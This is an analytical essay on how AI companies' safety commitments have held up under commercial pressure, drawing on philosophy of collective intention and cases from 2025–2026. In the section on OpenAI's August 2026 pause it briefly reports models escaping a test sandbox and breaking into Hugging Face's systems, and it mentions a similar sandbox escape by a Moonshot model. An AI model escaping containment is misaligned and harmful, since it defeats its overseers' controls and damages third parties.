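In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, opposing a plan to end the non-profit's control of the business. They argued that staff had treated OpenAI's charter as binding and that the company had used it to recruit. Their argument relied on both the published charter and a shared understanding among colleagues of how seriously to take it. Any who still owned shares were opposing a plan meant to attract investors. In May, OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control, but it had also been talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose powers probably mattered more than the brief.

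OpenAI's staff also opposed its Pentagon deal in 2026. At least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, according to Nolan. Google's employees got no similar concession, perhaps partly because fewer customers had noticed Google's deal.

That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within its norms "as they then stood", and ask OpenAI to keep Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.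 On Bratman's account of institutions, an unwritten norm can be a real rule if people follow it and criticise those who don't. But outsiders can hardly check what the norm was, and the colleagues who could confirm it now have a reason to stay out of the argument.

### What a petition can show

These protests might show that staff share an intention, or only that many individuals with similar views have some bargaining power. On Knudsen's account, a group with no decision-making procedure can still act together, but only if the relations between its members are essential to how it responds to events. A thousand people who separately fill in an online form hardly meet this test, because if one of them withdrew, the others wouldn't know or do anything differently.

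Turner's campaign comes closer. When Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging Google to stand with Anthropic against the Pentagon, more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart, and Turner wrote to them privately about the petition. Several senior employees agreed to back Dean if Dean confronted Pichai. These people were fitting their plans to one another's. But Turner's strategy relied on bargaining power. Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but could not easily replace a few stars, and the plan eventually depended on one of them.

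Bargaining power also seems to explain the contrast between 2018 and 2026. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs have weakened tech workers since then, and that companies hope AI may replace some engineers. She said Google had also made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. But this explains only why the later protest failed. People who share an aim can lose a strike, and customers who have never met can make a product fail by not buying it, so the outcome of a protest is poor evidence of how the protesters' intentions were related.

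The reasons employees give when they object are slightly better evidence of whether they share the commitment. An employee who says "we told the public we wouldn't do this" seems to regard the commitment as partly theirs, whereas one who says that mass surveillance is dangerous may be speaking only for themselves. But quoting a company's principles is also an effective way to embarrass it, and an employee who had never cared about the principles might quote them for that reason.

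The largest petition of 2026 shows how employees' similar views might become a shared intention. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support developing tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. The number later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories don't ask their own employers to slow down, because they say each company is under intense pressure not to do so alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge is one of Bratman's conditions for a shared intention, but the signatories haven't yet committed themselves to a plan that would require such an intention.

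The petition also shows how easily the meaning of "we" can shift. Dario Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive, alongside OpenAI's chief scientist and many junior staff, but the site presents their comments as personal. OpenAI then issued its own statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*: "We hope to contribute to work led by the U.S. government". That statement carries the company's authority, but the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the petition did not give the company a new intention by doing so.

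Protesters may share an intention that differs from the commitment their company published. In 2018 Google's staff wanted a policy that did not yet exist. The DeepMind employees who cited the principles in 2024 were 5% of the lab, and the rest may have stayed silent out of disagreement, fear or ignorance. The record suggests that small groups of organisers share an intention to protest, and that most signatories hold similar views. The best evidence that staff shared a company's own commitment is the former OpenAI employees' account of how colleagues treated the charter, but they gave it after leaving and while arguing a case.

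### Who is left to object

Departures can stop the remaining employees from objecting, even if none of them has changed their mind. Suppose ten testers at the example company all think a release would break the policy. One would object alone, another would object if one colleague already had, another if two had, and so on up to the last, who would object only after the other nine. If all ten are still there, the first objection leads to the other nine, but if the tester who would have objected alone has resigned, nobody objects.

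*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic in one week in February 2026. Those who quit Anthropic had left before it dropped its commitment to pause later that month. Resigning in protest may draw more attention than objecting from inside, but an employee can do it only once. Dean's threat to leave might have affected the Pentagon contract before Google signed it, but he left three months after the signing, too late to affect it.

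Turner doubts that objectors achieve much by staying. Senior people at DeepMind had defended their "seat at the table", and the contract still contained no binding limits. Turner adds that when people who made a pledge stay on without explanation, others learn to discount their next one. This argument is persuasive about executives who never use their influence, but less so about someone like the example company's head of safety, who can demand a vote that no outsider could.

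Staff who stay can also cooperate less. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule in August, and that some people at the company blamed low morale. But many DeepMind employees are cautious about open criticism because they fear it would harm their careers, Israel Wolman (2026) reports for the Israeli news site Ynet.

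Employees who replace those who leave also join on different terms. Laura Nolan says that Google's current staff did not necessarily expect to work for a defence contractor. People who join after the headlines about the Pentagon deal can hardly claim that they didn't expect it. On Gilbert's account, they have joined a company without the weapons pledge, so they have no standing to rebuke it for breaking a commitment that ended before they arrived.

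## How AI companies' safety commitments have fared under commercial pressure

Google dropped its pledge on weapons and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but AI companies have made many other safety commitments since 2023. To show that commercial pressure ended one of them, a critic needs evidence that the commitment became expensive to keep, a record of what the company then did, and some reason to think the expense was the cause. The last is usually the hardest to find. If the example company released its dangerous model on time, the executives might have given in to the two customers, or they might have seen better test results that morning.

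If keeping a safety commitment has never cost a company money, its record provides very little evidence of whether it would keep the commitment under commercial pressure. Suppose half of all companies would keep an expensive commitment 90% of the time, and the other half 30% of the time. Both kinds behave identically until keeping the commitment becomes expensive, so a clean record up to that point leaves the chance that a company is the more reliable kind at 50%. If the company then keeps the commitment at real expense, that chance rises to 75% (0.45 ÷ 0.60).

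### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, including to test models for dangers, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies complied.

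Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

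The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but only the 17% in its abstract fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

These scores measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke a commitment. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any. A company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

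A high score also doesn't show that a company kept its commitment. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that don't make audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated audio and images.

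The pattern of scores is slightly more informative about whether companies favoured the less burdensome commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company has to describe its product to sell it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, and only Google and Inflection met the one for empowering trust and safety teams. Companies that met the least burdensome commitments first would produce scores like these, but so would companies that were keener to publicise some activities than others. The study also can't show what any of them would have done without signing.

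### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies began signing a more demanding set of commitments. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the twenty signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. This last commitment closely resembles the example company's policy.

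By late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had published no safety framework, including all three Chinese companies (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai). Writing a framework takes some staff time but loses few customers, if any, so commercial pressure isn't the obvious explanation. A company might still avoid publishing one because it expects that keeping to it would be expensive.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. They also found the commitments so vague that it is difficult to predict what a company would decide or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company could therefore give way to commercial pressure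 without clearly breaking its commitments.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made a promise that is easier to test because it included a number. The company said that, over four years, it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which worked on controlling very advanced AI. OpenAI could have used that computing power to train and run the products it sells, so keeping the promise would leave less for them.

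Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team said it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power the company had promised it (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its roughly 25 members to other work.

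OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but it might have defended itself by pointing to the promise's wording. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the total every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI still has until July 2027. But if the company had planned to supply the chips later, it probably wouldn't have broken up the team that was waiting for them. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company's later growth should have made the promise easier to keep.

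(A similar figure reappeared in August 2026, when OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This has nothing to do with the 2023 promise.)

The evidence that OpenAI didn't keep the promise is stronger than the evidence about why. Leike complained publicly that products were taking priority and that the team was "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources also mention office politics. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing budgets, and he lost that influence after voting to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Five sources said the team's access to chips got worse after that, while another said it had been bad from the start. All of them spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and most research teams want more chips than they get. Still, OpenAI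 allocated scarce chips every quarter and repeatedly gave the team far less than it had promised, so it evidently preferred to use them for other work. Kahn's report doesn't establish how much of that work was selling products and how much was other research.

### Exceptions for rivals' conduct

Other companies have made their commitments partly conditional on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. As of 2025, Google DeepMind's framework stated more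 loosely that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a careful company protects the public less by withholding its model if anybody can already get dangerous help from a rival's. But the clauses make it harder to say that a company has broken a commitment, because a company that relaxes its safeguards as its framework allows has done what it said it would. To judge whether commitments survive commercial pressure, outsiders would then have to count uses of the exception as well as breaches. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment would at least let them count those uses.

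OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival is careless about safety. The example company couldn't have used it, because its rival is successful but has good safeguards. Google DeepMind's wording is weaker in this respect. If two companies each make their precautions conditional on the other's, both can keep their word by taking none, as with Velleman's conditional intentions.

OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the clause may have changed since.

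### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Companies have also accepted expensive restraint that no law required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two events in 2026 as the reasons for slowing down. In July, some models escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber risk in the company's Preparedness Framework.

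For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for desired results, on the latest models it planned to release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company also put its largest planned training run on hold and said it would not bill customers for the new monitoring. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards.

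This counts against the fear that a company will always find its models to be just below the threshold. Holden Karnofsky described strong pressure at Anthropic to reach that conclusion, yet OpenAI found that its models had reached the threshold and said so publicly. It is less clear how much credit the framework deserves. A company whose models have just broken into another firm's systems has good reasons to stop and improve its security even without a policy. OpenAI also began rewriting the policy the same month. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

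### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic's safety framework didn't require the delay either, since the company had withdrawn its general commitment to pause nine months earlier.

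A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to use its chips for later stages of training. Another commenter replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause, given how publicly Amodei had announced it. That seems right if the pause was an outright lie, but less so if it was a delay that happened to come at a convenient time.

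Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run probably does little to hold back dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

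This estimate measures the benefit to the world, which can be very different from what the company gives up. A six-week delay could lose Anthropic important customers while barely slowing the arrival of dangerous AI. The company's loss matters more for judging whether companies will make sacrifices for safety, but nobody outside Anthropic has a good estimate of that loss.

There are signs that the sacrifice was modest. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other parts of the essay, but they evidently did not panic. Amodei also argues that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. He asks people who join because of such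 a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff pushes companies towards caution as well as away from it, and Anthropic recovers some of what it loses by delaying.

At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The AI Futures Project expects this restriction to have more effect than the other one. It estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. But Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much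 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer inadequate almost beyond words.

The November delay also came two months after Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, so Anthropic's leaders were acting on a recently formed conviction.

### Moonshot's missing hacking skills

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't take them back or monitor their use. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release.

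*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a similar version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, and put it behind an open model from a rival, DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

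The lower score on the hacking test may not have reduced Moonshot's revenue, though. Far more customers want help with programming than with hacking, and the model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Moonshot also held back only part of the improvement in hacking ability. The model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, and was considerably more dangerous as a result.

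Political pressure may have contributed too. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. A week would hardly have been enough time to filter the training data and retrain the model, but Moonshot may have anticipated the proposal. The US government had accused the company in July of using banned chips, and in August its previous model drew scrutiny for escaping from a test sandbox. This official attention gave Moonshot reasons for caution that a less prominent company would not have had.

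### Which accounts the record supports

AI companies have shown both less and more restraint than their commitments required. OpenAI promised computing power and didn't deliver it, while Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause and later delayed training anyway. Predictions based only on the companies' published commitments in 2023 would have been wrong in both cases.

The simple summative view, which counts the intentions of all the staff, explains these cases poorly. The Superalignment team went without chips because a few executives refused its requests, and none of Kahn's sources blamed a change of opinion among OpenAI's employees. A summative view that counts only leaders explains the cases much better. The team's access to chips worsened, by most accounts, when Sutskever lost his influence, and Anthropic slowed down within months of Amodei becoming convinced that it should.

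On Bratman's account of institutions, OpenAI may never have had an institutional intention to provide the 20%, even if some of its leaders sincerely wanted to. OpenAI announced the promise publicly, but it allocated chips through a quarterly budget, and the promise apparently never became a rule of that process. List and Pettit could say much the same, since a company that doesn't adjust its budgets to reach a goal is not pursuing it. Both accounts allow that OpenAI made a pledge and that others can fairly hold the company to it.

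The record provides the least evidence about the two accounts that depend on relations between colleagues. Gilbert's account predicts who has the standing to complain when a company backs out, so a broken commitment is no evidence against it. Leike did complain as though OpenAI owed the team its chips, but people complain about ordinary broken promises in the same way. Bratman's account of small groups may fit the Superalignment team, which kept working and published research in December 2023 despite the shortage. If its members shared an intention, it helped them carry on but couldn't get them more chips.

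It is also hard to tell whether leaders' intentions or company procedures matter more, because the same few people usually control both. When Amodei wanted a delay, Anthropic's procedures produced one. A better test would be a case where executives wanted to release a model but their own policy stopped them. Astra comes closest, since a threshold in OpenAI's framework helped trigger the pause, but the executives probably wanted to slow down anyway after the Hugging Face breach.

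## What makes a company's commitment last

Executives can usually change the commitments they have to keep. A commitment is therefore more likely to survive commercial pressure if breaking it would be expensive for them, or if someone who feels the pressure less has to agree to the change.

### The value of being believed

Pettit thinks a group can pledge an intention because it foresees a reward for keeping its word, and the prospect of that reward stops it from changing its mind. This account assumes that a company is an agent that can weigh future benefits against present ones, and it implies that a large enough temptation will lead the company to break its pledge.

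Let G be what a company gains by breaking its pledge now, and B what it gains each year from being believed, for example because recruits and officials trust it. Next year's benefits count for less than this year's, so multiply them by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, for each year of waiting. If breaking the pledge would destroy all this trust, a company that looks n years ahead does better to keep it when

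G < B(d + d² + … + dⁿ).

Suppose the example company's revenue is $1 billion a year, so the delay threatens $200 million. Suppose also that being believed is worth $60 million a year and d is 0.9. If the company looks ahead indefinitely, the right-hand side is 60 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or $540 million, so it should keep the pledge. If more customers threaten to leave and G rises to $600 million, it should break the pledge. It should also break the pledge at the original $200 million if its executives care only about the next three years, because being believed is then worth 60 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about $146 million.

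The risk of losing trust deters a company only if it also expects to be caught. If outsiders have only a 30% chance of noticing the breach, the expected loss of trust falls from $540 million to $162 million, and breaking the pledge becomes profitable. Vague commitments make breaches harder to notice, so they weaken this deterrent even when a company cares about its reputation.

AI companies may have both a large prize to win and a short time horizon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that its core plan is for AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. An executive who believes this could think that almost the whole company is at stake, and that a reputation for caution will be worth little if the company loses.

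BP's retreat from its production target shows how the prospect of higher profits can weaken a public commitment. In 2020 the oil company said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40% from 2019 levels by 2030. In February 2023, after high energy prices had brought it record profits, it reduced the planned cut to 25%. Two years later it abandoned the cut and planned to increase production and spend less on renewable energy. A change of leader can't explain the first retreat, because Bernard Looney, the chief executive who had announced the original target, was still in charge. BP's shares rose the day it announced the smaller cut. It reported its profits the same day, but shareholders were clearly not punishing it for breaking its word. Reputation protects a commitment only if the people whose opinion matters to the company want the commitment kept.

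For a commitment to last, people must also blame the company for dropping it. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, GovAI's researchers observed that some people had lost trust in the company's promises. The researchers themselves found Anthropic's reasons largely convincing and had already thought it unlikely to pause, so the company could hardly have lost much of their trust.

### Who has to approve a change

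Someone who can adopt a company's commitment alone can probably drop it alone. In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies committed to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, in a statement published by their association, the Business Roundtable. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies which person or body had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that replied, 47 said the chief executive had signed without the board's approval.

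Boards normally approve major changes in how a company operates, so Bebchuk and Tallarita infer that the chief executives didn't regard the statement as a major change. Most of the companies didn't reply, but any whose boards had approved the statement would have had little reason to hide it. On Bratman's account of institutions, a chief executive's signature alone would have given a company a new intention only if the chief executive had the authority to set such policies.

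Anthropic's board must approve changes to its safety policy, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve a purpose and not to benefit particular people. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Their power to choose directors comes from a special share, called Class T, which at first let them choose only one out of five.

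If a company's intentions are whatever its procedures produce, it can make an intention last by giving part of the procedure to people who won't gain from a release. But Anthropic's trust can't veto an amendment to the company's safety policy, because the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) only requires the board to consult it. The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can replace directors who weaken the policy, but a model could reach customers before they found new ones. The trust probably influences directors mainly because they know it can remove them.

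Even the trust's board majority has depended on filling seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post from early October (loops, 2026), lists seven board seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

The trust had existed for more than two years when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or the board may have gone ahead over their objections. Mowshowitz thinks the trust seems well suited to governing a company but not to AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health organisation, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas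 from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but gave the buyers little say. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public's votes, and it disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the arrangement for 90 days, Lichtenberg reports. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a hostile investor couldn't replace all the directors at once.

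It is less clear who can abolish the trust. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried still said a large majority of investors had the power to end it. But loops found no such power in the company's charter, and presumes it is in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

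Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that votes on a few matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a plan for these votes to break ties. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's survival depends partly on the staff. That may protect it from impatient investors, but OpenAI's staff had shares to sell when they sided with Altman against the board.

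Investors can pressure a company by selling shares as well as by voting. Each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the initial price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but if a long pause cut the share price by a fifth, each would still lose about $800 million on the shares they plan to keep. A lower price would also make it harder to raise money for chips and to pay recruits in shares.

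Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's delay in November followed a quarter of slower growth, but its revenue was still rising fast, so this was a much milder test than a missed target would be.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI has given the body that oversees its mission more formal power. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety. The restructuring depends on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so OpenAI can't remove these powers by a vote alone.

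Nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, and Fried told Gioino that Sam Altman had selected the current board. The foundation also owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, so a delay that hurts the company also reduces the foundation's endowment. The foundation will seldom overrule the company's board while the same people sit on both, however strong its legal powers. Future directors might overrule it, and Fried worries that investors could then suffer.

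A stock market listing could weaken the arrangement before that happens. If OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, Fried would not be surprised to see the company go back to the attorneys general and ask them to modify the agreement. The attorneys general, who are elected or appointed officials with no shares in the company, would then decide whether the commitment survived. This is an advantage over a policy that only directors control.

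### Commitments that depend on rivals

A company may be willing to delay a release if its rivals do too. Suppose the example company and its rival can each delay a model for 90 days or release it now. The invented figures below show what each would gain or lose, in millions of dollars. They include the cost of the lawsuits and tighter regulation that both companies expect if two dangerous models are on the market.

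| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Example company delays | Each loses 20 | Company loses 200, rival gains 90 |
| Example company releases | Company gains 90, rival loses 200 | Each loses 60 |

The example company and its rival each do better by releasing, whatever the other does. If both release, each loses $60 million, but if both wait, each loses only $20 million. A commitment by one company to delay on its own is unstable because the rival gains by releasing anyway.

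If each company commits to delay for as long as the other does, a company that breaks the agreement gains only until its rival finds out and releases too. If gains and losses build up evenly over the 90 days, a company that cheats from the start and is caught after a week gains $7 million and then loses about $55 million, which is worse than losing $20 million by waiting. If the rival takes 60 days to notice, the cheat makes a net gain of $40 million. With these figures, the agreement holds only if each company can detect cheating within about 24 days.

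Companies can easily verify an agreement not to release a model, because a public release is obvious. An agreement not to train a model, or not to use one internally, is much harder to check. Checking would require inspectors inside each company or reliable records of how each company uses its chips. The inspectors would have to tell rivals whether a company was complying without revealing how its models work.

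On Pettit's account, a group can make its pledge conditional on what others do. But two companies that publish such pledges separately have not made a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, because they haven't committed themselves together, so neither owes the other anything if it withdraws. They also need to agree on a starting date, because otherwise each can wait for the other to go first.

Anthropic's policy shows why the starting point matters. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version also allowed this when a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under both versions, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and needed a reason to relax them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger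 ones if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful.

Both rules are conditional, but they have different results when nobody knows what rivals are doing. The old restrictions stayed in place in that case. Under the new policy, Anthropic needs evidence about rivals before it must delay to match careful ones, and it admits that it will often lack that evidence. Better verification would therefore make its commitment to delay apply more often. Another clause commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match any one competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but does not require it to delay while it tries.

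Mowshowitz also notes that most of the plans for slowing down in Anthropic's October filing depend on the whole industry. The exception is that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company even if no other company does. This is sensible because such evaluators could supply the evidence that a wider agreement needs. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks without waiting for anyone else, so a company can sometimes delay a model briefly even if it would not commit to doing so in general.

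### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks have tried to make a costly commitment together. In April 2021, 43 of them founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with support from the United Nations. Members agreed to cut the emissions linked to their lending and investments to net zero by 2050 and to publish interim targets. The alliance eventually grew to more than 140 banks. A bank that turned down a polluting client could hope that other members would do the same.

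The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025, and large Canadian banks soon followed. In April 2025 the remaining members relaxed the requirement to align with the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and the alliance closed in October.

The alliance could not punish a bank for leaving, and every departure left the remaining members with more competitors who were free to lend as they liked. On Gilbert's account, members had joined on the understanding that they could leave, much as Patty and Fred can each stop walking along Fifth Avenue. Poor verification doesn't explain the alliance's collapse, because banks announced their departures. When there is no penalty for leaving, being able to see that others have left only speeds up the collapse.

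The alliance is an imperfect test of commercial pressure because its members also faced political pressure. Republican officials had accused them of boycotting oil companies and breaking competition law, and the American banks left within weeks of Donald Trump's election. The banks might all have been responding to the same politicians rather than to each other. The later departures in Canada and Europe are easier to explain if banks were responding to each other, but those banks also do business in America, so they may have felt the same political pressure.

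AI companies could face a similar legal problem. Competition authorities are suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back products, even for a good reason. A government could remove this risk by approving the agreement or by ordering the delay itself, and it could also punish companies that withdrew.

### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

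The law leaves most of a framework's content to the company. The framework must explain how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, but the law sets no level of risk at which the company must stop. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The example company could apparently drop its delay, release the model the next day and publish the change and its justification three weeks later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because it doesn't allow a new version to be published late.

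New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks regardless of their own policies. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it must decide in advance which risks they will accept, and must not proceed with a model whose risks go beyond those. They can rewrite their frameworks, but must send each new version to the EU's AI Office and explain the changes. Meta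 refused to sign, so it must satisfy the Act in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

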